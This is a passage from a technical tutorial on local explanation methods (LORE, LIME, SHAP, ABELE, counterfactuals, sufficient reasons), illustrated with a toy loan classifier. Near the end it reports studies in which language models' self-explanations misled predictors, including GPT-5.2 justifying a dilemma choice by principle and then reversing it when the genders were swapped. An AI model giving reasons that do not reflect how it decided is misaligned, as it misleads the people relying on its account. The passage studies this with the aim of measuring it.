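- age over 17 and at most 25, job = other
- age > 25, income ≤ 1,500, job = other
- age > 25, income > 1,500

For each path, LORE counts the conditions that the applicant fails. The first two paths have one such condition each and the last two have two each, so LORE keeps the first two as counterfactual rules. The decision would change if the applicant earned more than 900 or had a different job. The 2018 paper prints "deny" as the outcome of both rules, which must be a misprint, since counterfactual rules lead to the opposite decision. The later version of the example has "grant".

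LORE can also turn a counterfactual rule into a specific altered case by making the smallest changes that satisfy the rule. For the first rule, the altered case is the same clerk with an income just over 900. The 2018 procedure doesn't check whether the black box would return "grant" for this case.

Applied to the loan classifier, the method does well. Suppose both searches find their best neighbours, and the tree first asks whether the applicant is over 25. If so, it asks whether the loan is small. If not, it asks whether the applicant is a clerk and then whether they own a car. The resulting explanation is:

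- rule: not over 25, not a clerk → deny
- counterfactual rule: over 25, amount at most 5k → grant
- counterfactual rule: not over 25, clerk, owns a car → grant

All three rules hold for the real classifier. But the tree is wrong about one input, a clerk over 25 who owns a car and asks for a large loan, because its neighbourhood contained no such case. That input is three changes away from the applicant and doesn't affect the explanation.

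The example favours LORE, because a small tree can express the bank's logic exactly and a linear model can't. *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (2023), which proposes a competing method, argues that LORE's generated data change the distribution of the original data, and that its rules tend to be overcomplicated because tree-building is greedy, picking the best split at each step without looking ahead. The first criticism is true of the loan case. Half of LORE's neighbourhood consists of grants, but the classifier grants only two of the 11 applications within two changes of the applicant's. The extra grants help to find the boundary between the decisions, but they also mean that the proportions in the tree are not chances of approval.

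*Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse* (2024) reports that, in tests, the LORE implementation recommended by its developers returned no counterfactual rules in rare cases. The software also splits a category such as "job" into one yes/no column per job and treats each column as an ordinary number, so a rule can require someone to be a clerk and an employer at once. This second problem probably comes from the implementation rather than the method, because the 2018 experiments used different tree-building software that could split a category into all its values at a single branch.

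### The no-free-lunch theorem

Changing the neighbourhood changed the linear surrogate in the loan case, and none of the neighbourhoods was satisfactory. Han and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. Let ℓ measure the error of a surrogate g on a single input, and define the distance between the black box f and a family G of simple models as:

d(f, G) = min over g ∈ G of (max over all inputs of ℓ)

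The quantity d(f, G) is the smallest worst-case error of any model in G. By the theorem, if a surrogate g* from G has error at most ε throughout one neighbourhood, however small ε is, then its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least d(f, G).

By definition, no model in G has a worst error below d(f, G). So g* must have an error at least that large on some input, and therefore in any neighbourhood that contains this input.

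For linear surrogates of the loan classifier, the distance measured by absolute error is exactly 1/2. In a linear model, the scores of AS and JC have the same total as the scores of AJ and SC. If every error were below 1/2, the first total would be more than 1 and the second less than 1, so at least one error must be 1/2 or more. A constant score of 1/2 achieves this minimum because its error is exactly 1/2 everywhere. The surrogate that always predicts "deny" has no error within one change of the applicant. By the theorem, its error must be at least 1/2 somewhere else, and it is 1 on all seven grants.

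The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It concerns the largest error in the second neighbourhood, not the average, and that neighbourhood may contain inputs that nobody cares about. A surrogate that fails only on 90-year-old clerks could still serve a 22-year-old well. The theorem is also uninformative when the distance is zero, which happens when G contains the black box. Decision trees with enough branches can reproduce the loan classifier exactly, so a single tree can be accurate in every neighbourhood.

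Asking for the best explanation makes little sense until someone specifies which neighbourhood it should cover. Han and colleagues show that eight well-known methods fit a linear model around x and differ only in the neighbourhood and the measure of error. One of them is KernelSHAP, a way of computing SHAP's scores that has the same form as LIME but weights the variants differently. So when LIME and KernelSHAP give different explanations of a refusal, neither is necessarily wrong.

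Their experiments support this. For a neural network trained on the life expectancy data, they removed or disturbed the features that each method had ranked as unimportant and measured how much the prediction changed. LIME, KernelSHAP and other methods that learn from removing or scaling down features did best when they set features to zero, while methods based on small changes did best when they added small random noise. The choice of test therefore partly determines which method does best.

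### Different answers from the same method

Because LIME samples at random, an applicant who asks twice may also get two different explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that this uncertainty could make people doubt the classifier as well. Ribeiro and colleagues had earlier described LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise because it gives distant variants little weight.

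The weighting has limited benefit because reducing the weight of distant variants doesn't create any nearby ones. If LIME is equally likely to keep any number of words from 0 to 30 in a 30-word text, the variants lose half their words on average, and only about 160 of 5,000 differ from the original by a single word. With a narrow kernel, the surrogate therefore depends on a small number of samples, which change from run to run. Han and colleagues add that, as far as they know, LIME implementations don't hold back any variants for testing, so the surrogate can overfit a small sample without anyone noticing.

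LORE has the same problem to some degree. Guidotti and colleagues ran it ten times on each case and compared the features in the ten rules. For a neural network on the German credit data, the average overlap was 0.69, where 1 would mean the same features every time. This was better than the 0.53 they measured for Anchors.

This kind of variation isn't always an error. In the loan case, the tree could have started with any of the other three features, because they all separate grants from denials equally well. Depending on how the program breaks ties, the rule will include either age or amount, together with either job or car. All four possible rules are true, but an applicant who received two of them on different days might conclude that the bank was making up its reasons.

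### Newer surrogates

LEMON, a 2023 method, improves on LIME's sampling by drawing variants directly from a ball around x, so that most of them fall in the region being explained. For each variant, it picks a random direction and a random distance from x, with the distances distributed to match LIME's weights. It then fits a linear model, as LIME does.

Shrestha and colleagues keep LEMON's sampling but replace the linear model with a spline, a curve made of straight pieces that join at points called knots. Each piece comes from a hinge function, such as max(0, income − 900), which is zero up to an income of 900 and rises steadily after that. The spline can also multiply hinges together, so it could show that a car helps only if the applicant works as a clerk.

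They compared the three methods on five datasets, three types of classifier and six kernel widths. For each explanation, they drew 50,000 new points around x and measured the root-mean-square error between the surrogate's predictions and the classifier's probabilities. On average, LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's, and the spline's was 32% lower than LEMON's and 65% lower than LIME's. Since LEMON and the spline method sample in the same way, the 47% reduction comes roughly from better samples and the 32% reduction from a more flexible model.

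The comparison with LEMON is more trustworthy than the one with LIME. For a neural network on breast cancer data, LIME's error at its default width was 0.985. A surrogate that always predicted a probability of 0.5 would explain nothing, but its error could never exceed 0.5, so LIME did worse in this test than that surrogate would have. Either LIME's samples represented the test region very badly or something in the set-up put it at a disadvantage. The spline doesn't always have the lowest error. In the same test, its error was 0.287 and LEMON's was 0.228.

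The explanation that the user receives also differs from the surrogate. Shrestha and colleagues reduce the spline to one number per feature by combining the coefficients of its hinges. Their formula counts a hinge's full coefficient even if the hinge is zero at x. If the classifier rewards income only above 900, an applicant who earns 800 could see a large score for income even though their income had no effect. The spline imitates the classifier more closely than a line does, but the summary loses much of what the spline captures. They also claim that the spline is about as readable as a linear model, but they didn't test this on people. Finally, a ball around x makes sense for income but not for a yes-or-no feature such as owning a car.

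In *Stable and actionable explanations of black-box models through factual and counterfactual rules*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2022) present a successor to LORE designed to give more consistent explanations across runs. They generate several random neighbourhoods, fit a tree to each and merge the trees into one that gives every input the label the separate trees would give it together. Averaging over several neighbourhoods makes the result less dependent on any one of them, but requires several times as many queries.

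The new version also fixes some weaknesses of the original. Its fitness functions use the classifier's probabilities where these are available, so the search can detect when a variant is approaching the opposite decision. If the merged tree classifies x differently from the black box, the algorithm starts again, which enforces the condition c(x) = b(x) that the 2018 definitions left out. The program submits each altered case to the black box and discards it if the decision doesn't change. Users can also specify features that must stay fixed, such as sex, so that the program doesn't suggest changing them to get a loan.

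*Explanations Go Linear* (Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2025) introduces ILLUME, which trains a single surrogate for all cases instead of sampling a neighbourhood around each one. A neural network first learns to produce a table of weights W(x) for each case x. Multiplying the case by its table gives a new description, z = W(x)x. ILLUME then fits one simple model to the new descriptions of all the cases in a dataset. If that model is linear, a short calculation converts its weights back into weights for the original features, which differ from one applicant to the next because W(x) does.

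Once trained, ILLUME explains a new case without generating variants, so it gives the same explanation each time. It also needs only a dataset and the classifier's outputs for it, so it suits someone who has a file of past decisions but cannot submit new cases. Piaggesi and colleagues report that its explanations are more accurate, robust and efficient than those of existing methods. But the table W(x) comes from a neural network that is itself a black box. An applicant can see that income had a weight of 0.8 in their case, but not why it was 0.8 for them and 0.3 for someone else.

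## Choosing the form of the answer

LIME gave the loan applicant a list of weights and LORE gave a set of rules because their designers had chosen those forms before anyone queried the classifier. The form is the explanation domain E in the formal definition, and it determines which facts about the classifier an explanation can express. For example, a list of four weights cannot express that being over 25 helps only with a small loan, no matter how many queries the method makes.

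The table shows what the young applicant could receive in each of the common forms.

| Form | A possible answer | What it expresses | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | all four answers counted equally against you | each feature's average effect on the output | which features work together |
| Rule | not over 25, not a clerk → deny | conditions that keep the decision the same | what would change it |
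| Counterfactual | over 25 and at most 5k → grant | one change that reverses the decision | other changes that would also work |
| Example | the bank also refused a clerk over 25 who had no car and wanted a large loan | the decision on one similar case | which similarities and differences matter |
| Highlighted part | the form with all four lines marked | where the relevant information is | what about it mattered |
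| Sentence | any of the above, in words | anything that language can express | any guarantee that it is true |

Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2025) compare three of these forms in *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems*. They argue that feature weights don't show people what to do. Counterfactuals do, but one decision can have many of them, and they may contradict each other. Rules summarise a pattern across many inputs, but finding them takes more computation.

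The review *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats* sorts methods by whether they produce numbers, rules, text, visuals or a mixture. These categories describe how an answer looks rather than what the recipient learns from it, since the same counterfactual could appear as a rule, a sentence or a picture.

### From raw inputs to readable units

A classifier receives a 28 × 28 greyscale image as 784 numbers, and a list of 784 weights would be too long to be useful. Explanations therefore use larger units, such as words or image patches, and the choice of units limits how precise the answer can be. When Guidotti and colleagues ran LIME on handwritten digits, the highlighted areas covered nearly all of the image, and each area counted either wholly for or wholly against the label. They suspect this came from how LIME divided the image. If a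 whole handwritten nine forms one patch, it gets a single weight, which cannot show that the closed loop mattered and the tail did not.

Explanations of loan decisions also need to translate the model's inputs back into the questions on the form. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built a credit model from 32,581 loan applications with eleven features each. The model received 17 columns because the software had replaced the loan's purpose with five yes/no columns and home ownership with three. An attribution method that works on these columns gives the applicant five numbers for the one question about the loan's purpose, and someone must decide how to combine them.

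Rorseth and colleagues use whole documents as units. They study language models that receive retrieved documents along with a question, and look for rules about which documents are present. In their example, a clinic's system recommends an ineffective treatment for Long COVID whenever one particular document is among the three it retrieved. Three documents allow only eight combinations, so a program can test them all. Because the model returns free text rather than a label, the user also has to supply a yes/no test, such as whether the answer recommends a treatment outside a list of effective ones. A second language model may have to apply the test. If the test gives wrong results, the rule can be wrong even when the search has no errors.

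An explanation can be easy to read and still confuse an expert. *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* points out that a rule might use a blood pressure threshold that differs from accepted medical guidelines. A doctor would understand the rule but wonder where the threshold came from.

### Size limits and the assumption of readability

In the survey's preprint, Guidotti and colleagues list decision trees, rules and linear models as the forms the literature recognises as interpretable. This list is mostly a convention. They found that only a few of the papers they reviewed considered the user's expertise, and none measured how long people need to understand an explanation. Instead, researchers limit the size of the answer: the number of non-zero weights in a linear model, the depth of a tree, or the number of conditions in a rule. Guidotti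 and colleagues call these rough approximations and add that the right size depends on the situation, since someone facing an imminent disaster needs a simpler explanation than someone processing a loan.

The loan classifier shows how a size limit can do harm. Suppose a designer allows only two non-zero weights. The best linear surrogate gives all four features the same weight, so the program has to break a tie and could return any of the six possible pairs. An applicant who changes both features in the pair would get the loan with only two of these pairs and would still be denied with the other four. A limit of one condition per rule is no better, since "not over 25 → deny" is wrong for a quarter of the inputs it covers.

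Size can also be a poor measure of how hard an answer is to follow. The bank's logic fits into an ordered list of rules:

1. If the applicant is a clerk and owns a car, grant.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant is over 25 and asks for at most 5k, grant.
3. Otherwise, deny.

The young applicant falls under the third rule, which has no conditions. Judged by the number of conditions, the usual measure, it is the simplest rule possible, but readers can understand it only after reading the other two and working out why neither applies. Guidotti and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest using the average number of conditions one has to check to classify a case. That is a fairer measure, though it still doesn't test how well readers understand the rules.

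### SHAP and the division of credit

SHAP gives each feature one number, which it calculates by treating the features as players in a cooperative game who divide a payoff. The payoff is the classifier's output. The method needs a value function v(S), the average output when we know only the features in the set S. The contribution of feature j to S is the change in v when we learn j as well. This change depends on what we already know, so SHAP averages it over every possible set. The formula, as given in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), is:

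φⱼ(x) = Σ over S not containing j of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × (v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S))

Here d is the number of features. If we reveal the features one at a time in random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before j. The values add up to the difference between the output for x and the average output.

According to *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023), no other attribution has all four of the following properties:

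- Efficiency: the values add up to the whole difference.
- Symmetry: two features that contribute equally to every set get equal values.
- Uninformativeness: a feature that never contributes anything gets zero.
- Additivity: the values for the sum of two models are the sums of their values.

This is a good argument for using the Shapley value to divide a payoff, but it doesn't show that dividing a payoff answers the applicant's question.

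In the loan case, we score a grant as 1 and a denial as 0, and assume that all 16 inputs are equally likely. Before we know anything about the applicant, the average output is 7/16. A single "no" closes one of the two routes to a loan, and the average falls to 1/4, the chance that the other route is open. A "no" from each pair closes both routes, and the average falls to 0. The table shows the calculation of the value for A, the applicant's age.

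| Already known | v before learning A | v after | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 7/16 | 1/4 | −3/16 | 1/4 |
| S | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/12 |
| J | 1/4 | 0 | −1/4 | 1/12 |
| C | 1/4 | 0 | −1/4 | 1/12 |
| S and J | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/12 |
| S and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/12 |
| J and C | 1/4 | 0 | −1/4 | 1/12 |
| S, J and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The weighted changes add up to −7/64. The calculation is the same for the other three features, so each also gets −7/64. The total is −7/16, as it should be.

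The rows of the table still show which conditions the bank pairs. Learning the applicant's age changes nothing if we already know that the loan is large, but it rules out the only remaining way to get the loan if we know only that the applicant is not a clerk. The sum removes this information. A different bank that granted loans for (A and J) or (S and C) would give the applicant exactly the same four values, but being over 25 and asking for a small loan would not be enough to get a loan there.

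The values also depend on who else applies, because SHAP compares each applicant against an average over all applicants. If 90% of applicants answered "yes" to each question, independently of the other questions, each of the young applicant's answers would get about −0.24 instead of −0.11. If only 10% did, each would get about −0.005.

Calculating SHAP values exactly takes a lot of computation when a model has many input columns. Pratama and Tseng's 17 columns have 131,072 subsets, and averaging each over their background sample of 200 applicants would take about 26 million predictions to explain one decision. Like most users of SHAP, they used an approximation.

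### Two ways to average over what is unknown

The definition of v(S) leaves open how to average over the features outside S. There are two common ways:

- Conditional averaging uses only people who share the known values: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].
- Marginal averaging keeps the known values fixed and draws the remaining ones from the whole population, whether or not they fit together: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

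The literature also calls them observational and interventional. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), they give the same result only when the features are independent. The features are independent in the loan case with equally likely inputs, so −7/64 is correct either way.

Suppose a smaller bank asks applicants whether they have a car and a garage, but grants a loan to anyone with a car and ignores everything else. Half the applicants have both, and the other half have neither. For an applicant with neither, marginal averaging gives the car −1/2 and the garage 0. Conditional averaging gives each of them −1/4, because it takes into account that applicants without a garage also have no car.

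The marginal values describe this bank's classifier correctly, while the conditional ones attribute half of the outcome to a feature the classifier never uses. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) also favors marginal values. It builds on an argument by Janzing and colleagues that marginal averaging corresponds to intervening on a feature, and concludes that nobody should use the conditional approach with correlated features. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) adds that the intervention changes the classifier's inputs, not the things in the world they represent, so setting "job" to "clerk" in the software doesn't give the applicant a clerk's income.

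Marginal averaging also has a drawback. To calculate the garage's value, it submits applications from people who own a car but have no garage, and no such people exist. A real classifier would have had no such cases in its training data, so its outputs for them could be arbitrary, and they would still affect the explanation.

Conditional values can also reveal indirect influence, where a feature matters because it predicts others that the model uses. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that some researchers want attributions to detect this. The admissions program at St George's, for example, did not take ethnicity as an input. If an auditor added ethnicity to the data, marginal averaging would give it a value of zero, while conditional averaging could show that surnames and birthplaces were standing in for it.

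The marginal version seems the better default for outcome explanation, since the problem is to explain b(x), not the population. But recipients often can't tell which version they have. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) points out that the original SHAP paper defined its values with conditional averages but approximated them with marginal ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends that researchers name the version they compute, and a bank that sends SHAP values to its customers could reasonably do the same.

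### Examples instead of numbers

People often justify a decision by pointing to similar cases, and Guidotti and colleagues designed ABELE to do this for images. It returns exemplars, which are similar images with the same label, and counter-exemplars, which are similar images with a different label. ABELE generates these images rather than choosing them from a collection.

ABELE depends on an adversarial autoencoder, a set of three neural networks. The encoder compresses an image into a few numbers, its latent code, and the decoder turns a code back into an image. The discriminator estimates whether a code could have come from a real image. For handwritten digits the code has only four numbers, for pictures of clothing eight, and for small colour photographs sixteen. ABELE explains the label of an image x as follows:

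1. Encode x as a latent code z.
2. Use LORE's genetic algorithm to generate codes near z, some with the same label as x and some with other labels. To find the label of a code, decode it and submit the resulting image to the black box. Discard codes that the discriminator rejects.
3. Fit a decision tree to the labelled codes. Read off the rule that z satisfies and the closest rules that lead to another label.
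4. Generate more random codes and keep those that satisfy one of these rules and pass the discriminator. Decode them into exemplars and counter-exemplars.
5. Subtract each exemplar from x, pixel by pixel, and take the median difference for each pixel. The result is a saliency map.

The map shows which areas x shares with the exemplars and which can vary without changing the label. For one handwritten nine, the exemplars included some that looked much like a four but still had a closed loop at the top. A counter-exemplar labeled "four" had a gap in the loop, which a person can see at a glance.

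As described, the fourth step checks that a new code satisfies the tree's rule but doesn't submit the decoded image to the black box. If the tree is wrong about that code, the user sees an exemplar that the black box would label differently. Querying the black box once per image would prevent this.

The decoder can also introduce errors. On the colour photographs, its reconstruction error was 20.26 for training images and 45.12 for new ones. When users compare a decoded image with the original photograph, some of the differences may therefore be unrelated to the classifier.

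Guidotti and colleagues tested ABELE on three sets of images with two black boxes, a random forest and a deep neural network. On all three sets, ABELE's decision tree agreed with the random forest more often than LIME's linear model did. For the neural network, LIME was slightly more faithful, although its results varied more from image to image.

They also measured stability, which is how much a saliency map changes relative to a small change in the image. Lower scores are better. On digits with added noise, ABELE scored 0.380, a simple gradient map 0.393 and LIME 1.485. On the photographs, the gradient map did better than ABELE, scoring 0.468 to ABELE's 0.575. Stability is worth having, but a method that returned the same map for every image would get a perfect score.

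The exemplars themselves are harder to evaluate. Since Guidotti and colleagues could not run an experiment with people, they gave the exemplars to a simple program that assigns each new image the label of the most similar exemplar. With one to four exemplars, the program was more accurate than with images chosen by either of two existing methods, but with more exemplars, one of those methods did better. This test measures how well the exemplars represent the true categories, not whether they help anyone understand why the black box labelled one image as it did.

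Examples also leave the recipient to make the comparison. Suppose the bank shows the young applicant a successful application from a clerk over 25 who owns a car. The applicant sees three differences and cannot tell that age was irrelevant.

### A language model's own reason

A language model can itself be the classifier. The user describes the applicant in words and asks for a decision and a reason. The reason is a sentence, which is an element of E, and obtaining it does not require building a surrogate or generating a neighbourhood. A sentence can also express what a list of weights cannot, for instance that a car helps only applicants who work as clerks. But nothing in this procedure ensures that the sentence describes how the model reached its decision.

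Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether such reasons help predict the model's answers in similar cases. They gave 18 language models yes/no questions from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Each model answered and explained its answer. Five language models, some of them among the 18, then guessed that model's answer to a second case from the same dataset, which differed from the first in at most two features. They guessed once without the explanation and once with it. The study used 7,000 such pairs of cases.

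The measure, normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, they have gained 10 of a possible 30 points, an NSG of 33%. The 18 models scored between 11.0% and 36.5%, with raw accuracy gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Every model's explanations helped on average, but most of the predictors' errors remained. Random variation in the models' answers accounts for only some of those errors. For one model with an NSG of 35.6%, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached 77.8%.

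Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. The original explanations did better in every model family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. They take this as evidence that models have some privileged access to their own decision-making, but the advantage is small. In the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with those of other models. Most of the benefit therefore came from having any sensible explanation of the answer, even one from a model that could not have known how the decision was made.

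Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on and cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. If a bank gave an applicant a reason like this, it would look no different from a good one, and the applicant would prepare for the wrong thing.

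The average NSG also varied by subject, from 42.8% for questions about diabetes to 6.0% for moral dilemmas. The tests gave the models no obvious incentive to hide anything, and Mayne and colleagues leave open how far the results would hold with such an incentive.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also found gains, using general-knowledge questions and three older models. Explanations raised the prediction accuracy of a weaker language model acting as judge by about 30 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15. The gains were similar whether the explained model reasoned step by step before answering or justified its answer afterwards, so an explanation can help with prediction even if it played no part in producing the answer.

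Studies of financial data are less encouraging. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) introduced a comparison between language models' explanations of their credit decisions and their SHAP values. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) asked models whether each feature raised or lowered their predictions, and their answers matched the SHAP values only slightly more than half the time, little better than guessing. This result is consistent with Mayne and colleagues' findings, because describing a feature's general effect is a different task from giving the reason for one decision. SHAP values are also an imperfect standard, for the reasons above.

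### Rewording another explainer's output

More often, a language model has no part in the decision and only puts another method's output into words. Its wording can't improve on the explanation it was given. Even if it reworded the SHAP values in the loan case perfectly, the applicant would learn that all four answers counted equally against them, but wouldn't learn about the two pairs.

The rewording may also be wrong. Pratama and Tseng combined SHAP and LIME scores for their credit model and passed the four most important features, with the direction of each effect, to a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. They took the usual precautions, such as keeping the prompt short and telling the language model to avoid numbers. In the case they audited, it said that three features raised the risk of default when they lowered it according to the scores.

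They link this failure to instability in the scores. SHAP and LIME picked mostly the same top ten features but ranked them differently, and the score for income was positive for about half the applicants and negative for the rest. The mixed signs are less worrying than they sound, because SHAP compares each applicant with the average, so income should count in favour of people who earn a lot and against people who earn little. Unstable scores also wouldn't explain the reversals, because the language model had the directions for this applicant in its prompt and only needed to repeat them. The simpler explanation is that the small model copied them incorrectly. One audited case can't show how often this happens or whether a larger model would do the same.

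A language model that receives no scores is in a worse position. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) compares models that repeat a supplied ranking of features with models that must produce their own ranking for someone else's credit classifier. It warns that models producing their own ranking may choose plausible credit-risk factors that don't reflect what the classifier does. An explanation based on those factors could sound right to a loan officer because it repeats what people generally believe about credit.

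The clinical system from Pisa uses a language model in both roles. In preliminary tests on diabetes data, its random forest classifier was right for 75% of patients and the language model for 71%. The two agreed on 82% of patients. For the other 18%, the system withholds the language model's own reason, which would support the opposite diagnosis.

The two kinds of sentence need different checks. For a reworded explanation, a program can compare each claim with the scores behind it and reject the text if it names a feature that was not supplied or reverses the direction of a feature's effect. Pratama and Tseng recommend a check of this kind before anyone sees the text. A language model's own reason has no such scores behind it, so it can be tested from outside only by changing the case and querying the model again.

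## Reasons that suffice and changes that reverse the decision

Changing the instance and querying the classifier again can test an explanation or define one. A sufficient reason is a set of feature values that keeps the decision the same whatever values the other features take. A counterfactual is a change to the instance that would reverse the decision. Both definitions refer to the black box b itself, so an explanation taken from a bad surrogate may not satisfy them.

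### Sufficient reasons

A set of features K is a sufficient reason for b(x) if b(z) = b(x) for every input z that agrees with x on all the features in K. These inputs are the completions of the partial form that keeps x's answers for the features in K and leaves the rest blank.

The set of all features is always sufficient, because its only completion is x. It gives the rule that merely repeats the form and the decision. To exclude that rule, we require K to be minimal, meaning that no smaller set inside K is sufficient. *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) calls a minimal sufficient reason an abductive explanation.

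The bank grants a loan if (A and S) or (J and C), and the young applicant answered "no" to all four. Either pair is enough for a loan, so a set of answers guarantees a denial only if it includes a "no" from each pair. This gives four minimal sufficient reasons: {A, J}, {A, C}, {S, J} and {S, C}. For example, {A, J} means "you are not over 25 and not a clerk, so the bank would refuse you whatever the amount and whether or not you own a car".

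The rule that Guidotti and colleagues give for this applicant has three conditions: aged 25 or under, no job, and a loan of more than 5k. For the bank in our example, the rule is sufficient because it contains {A, J}. It is not minimal, since we could drop either the age or the amount and the other two conditions would still guarantee a denial. A smaller loan would help only if the applicant were also over 25, though someone who reads all three conditions might reasonably expect it to help on its own.

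A minimal reason cannot be shortened, but it may not be the smallest. The same decision can have one minimal reason with two features and another with six. Finding the smallest reason is usually harder than finding a minimal one.

### Reversals, and how they relate to reasons

Ignatiev and colleagues define a contrastive explanation as a minimal set of features such that some change to those features alone alters the decision. The loan case has two such sets, {A, S} and {J, C}, which correspond to the two counterfactual rules in the LORE paper.

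Each of the four reasons shares a feature with each of the two reversals. This is an instance of a general theorem, which Ignatiev and colleagues derive from Raymond Reiter's work on fault diagnosis in the 1980s. The minimal sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets that share at least one feature with every minimal reversal, and the same holds with reasons and reversals swapped.

K is sufficient if and only if it hits every reversal, meaning that it shares at least one feature with each. If K misses some reversal, we can make that reversal without changing any feature in K, and the decision changes, so K is not sufficient. Conversely, if K is not sufficient, some completion gets a different decision, and the features on which it differs from x include a minimal reversal that K misses.

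The reversals also show which conditions the bank pairs, and SHAP values cannot show this. For the bank that pairs age with job and amount with car, the reversals are {A, J} and {S, C}.

The theorem is useful for catching omissions, including one in the paper by Ignatiev and colleagues. Their running example is a decision tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip a text. The tree predicts "skip" for any long text, "read" for a short text that starts a new thread, and "read" for a short follow-up only if the author is known. For a short text by a known author that starts a new thread, they give {short, new thread} as the only abductive explanation. But {short, known author} is also sufficient, because the tree predicts "read" for a short text by a known author in either kind of thread. The decision reverses if we change the length, or if we change the thread and the author together,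 so the minimal hitting sets are {length, thread} and {length, author}, one for each explanation.

Programs use the same connection to find a smallest sufficient reason. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) points out that finding the reversals first and then computing a smallest hitting set is often faster than searching directly. The hitting-set step is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, but modern solvers can handle it in practice. For decision trees, *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows how to list all the minimal reversals in polynomial time, which is not possible for all the sufficient reasons. LORE's surrogate is a decision tree, so one could list all its minimal reversals quickly and then check each against the black box.

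### Counterfactuals with values

A minimal reversal specifies which features to change but not their new values. This is enough for yes/no features, which have only one other value, but not for a feature like income. In an example from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a person with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan and learns that the bank would have offered one at £45,000.

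In their definition, a counterfactual explanation states that the classifier returned one result because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally it describes the closest possible world in which the result is different. Finding it is an optimisation problem:

minimise d(x, x′) over all inputs x′ with b(x′) = y′

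Here y′ is the decision the person wants and d is a measure of distance. Wachter and colleagues propose a weighted Manhattan distance. It divides the change in each feature by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much its values typically vary, and adds up the results. They write that the right distance depends on the case. Philosophers have long disagreed about how to compare possible worlds, and Wachter and colleagues leave that debate to later work.

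The choice of d affects which reversal counts as closest. If d counts changed answers, the two reversals in the loan case are equally close, at a distance of two. If d measures the size of each change, we have to compare growing four years older and borrowing 5k less with finding a clerk's job and buying a car. Dividing each numerical change by that feature's typical variation puts years and money on a common scale, but someone still has to decide how much a new job counts. Guidotti and colleagues note that the counterfactuals of Wachter and colleagues varied considerably with the distance used. LORE's results hardly changed across the three distances Guidotti and colleagues tried, and they attribute this to its decision tree, which turns individual inputs into general patterns.

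The nearest altered case may also be unrealistic. An optimiser that only minimises distance might raise an unemployed applicant's income without changing their employment status. Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating changes in income and career together, so that the result is realistic.

The person may also be unable to make the change. The young applicant can ask for a smaller loan today but can't be over 25 for several years. That leaves the job and the car, and the car isn't much help if the loan was meant to pay for it. LORE's measure of minimality counts the conditions the applicant fails but doesn't account for whether the applicant can change them. Guidotti and colleagues mention in a footnote that for someone aged 26, "25 or under" looks closer than "over 30", although nobody can get younger.

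Treating age as fixed also changes the sufficient reasons. If the applicant's age stays under 26, {J} alone guarantees a denial, and so does {C}. "You are not a clerk" is therefore a sufficient reason for denying a young applicant, though not for denying applicants in general.

Explanations should still include some changes that people can't make, because these can help someone contest a decision. In an illustration from the COMPAS data, Guidotti and colleagues describe an African-American defendant under 40 whom the classifier rates as high-risk. The two counterfactuals are being over 40 and being Native American. Neither is useful as advice, but if testing the black box confirmed that changing only the race lowers the rating, the defendant would have strong grounds for a complaint. Wachter and colleagues list contesting a decision and changing a future one as separate aims, and a filter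 designed for one can remove changes that are useful for the other.

A counterfactual describes only how the classifier behaves. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who trusts people more if they are Capricorns. "If she had been a Leo, he would have trusted her less" can be true even though star signs have nothing to do with honesty. Similarly, a counterfactual about income is not evidence that income predicts repayment.

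### Reasons that almost always suffice

Sufficient reasons are often too long to be useful. Koriche and Bounia cite psychological research that people can track only four or five interacting variables, and even the smallest sufficient reason may need many more. One response is to limit the size of the reason and accept some exceptions.

Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming*, measure the exceptions by the precision error:

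ε(K) = P[ b(z) ≠ b(x), given that z agrees with x on K ]

The input z is drawn at random from a chosen distribution. Precision is 1 − ε(K), and a sufficient reason has zero error. The table shows the precision of "deny" for the young applicant when all 16 inputs are equally likely.

| "No" answers we keep | Completions | Denied | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 16 | 9 | 0.56 |
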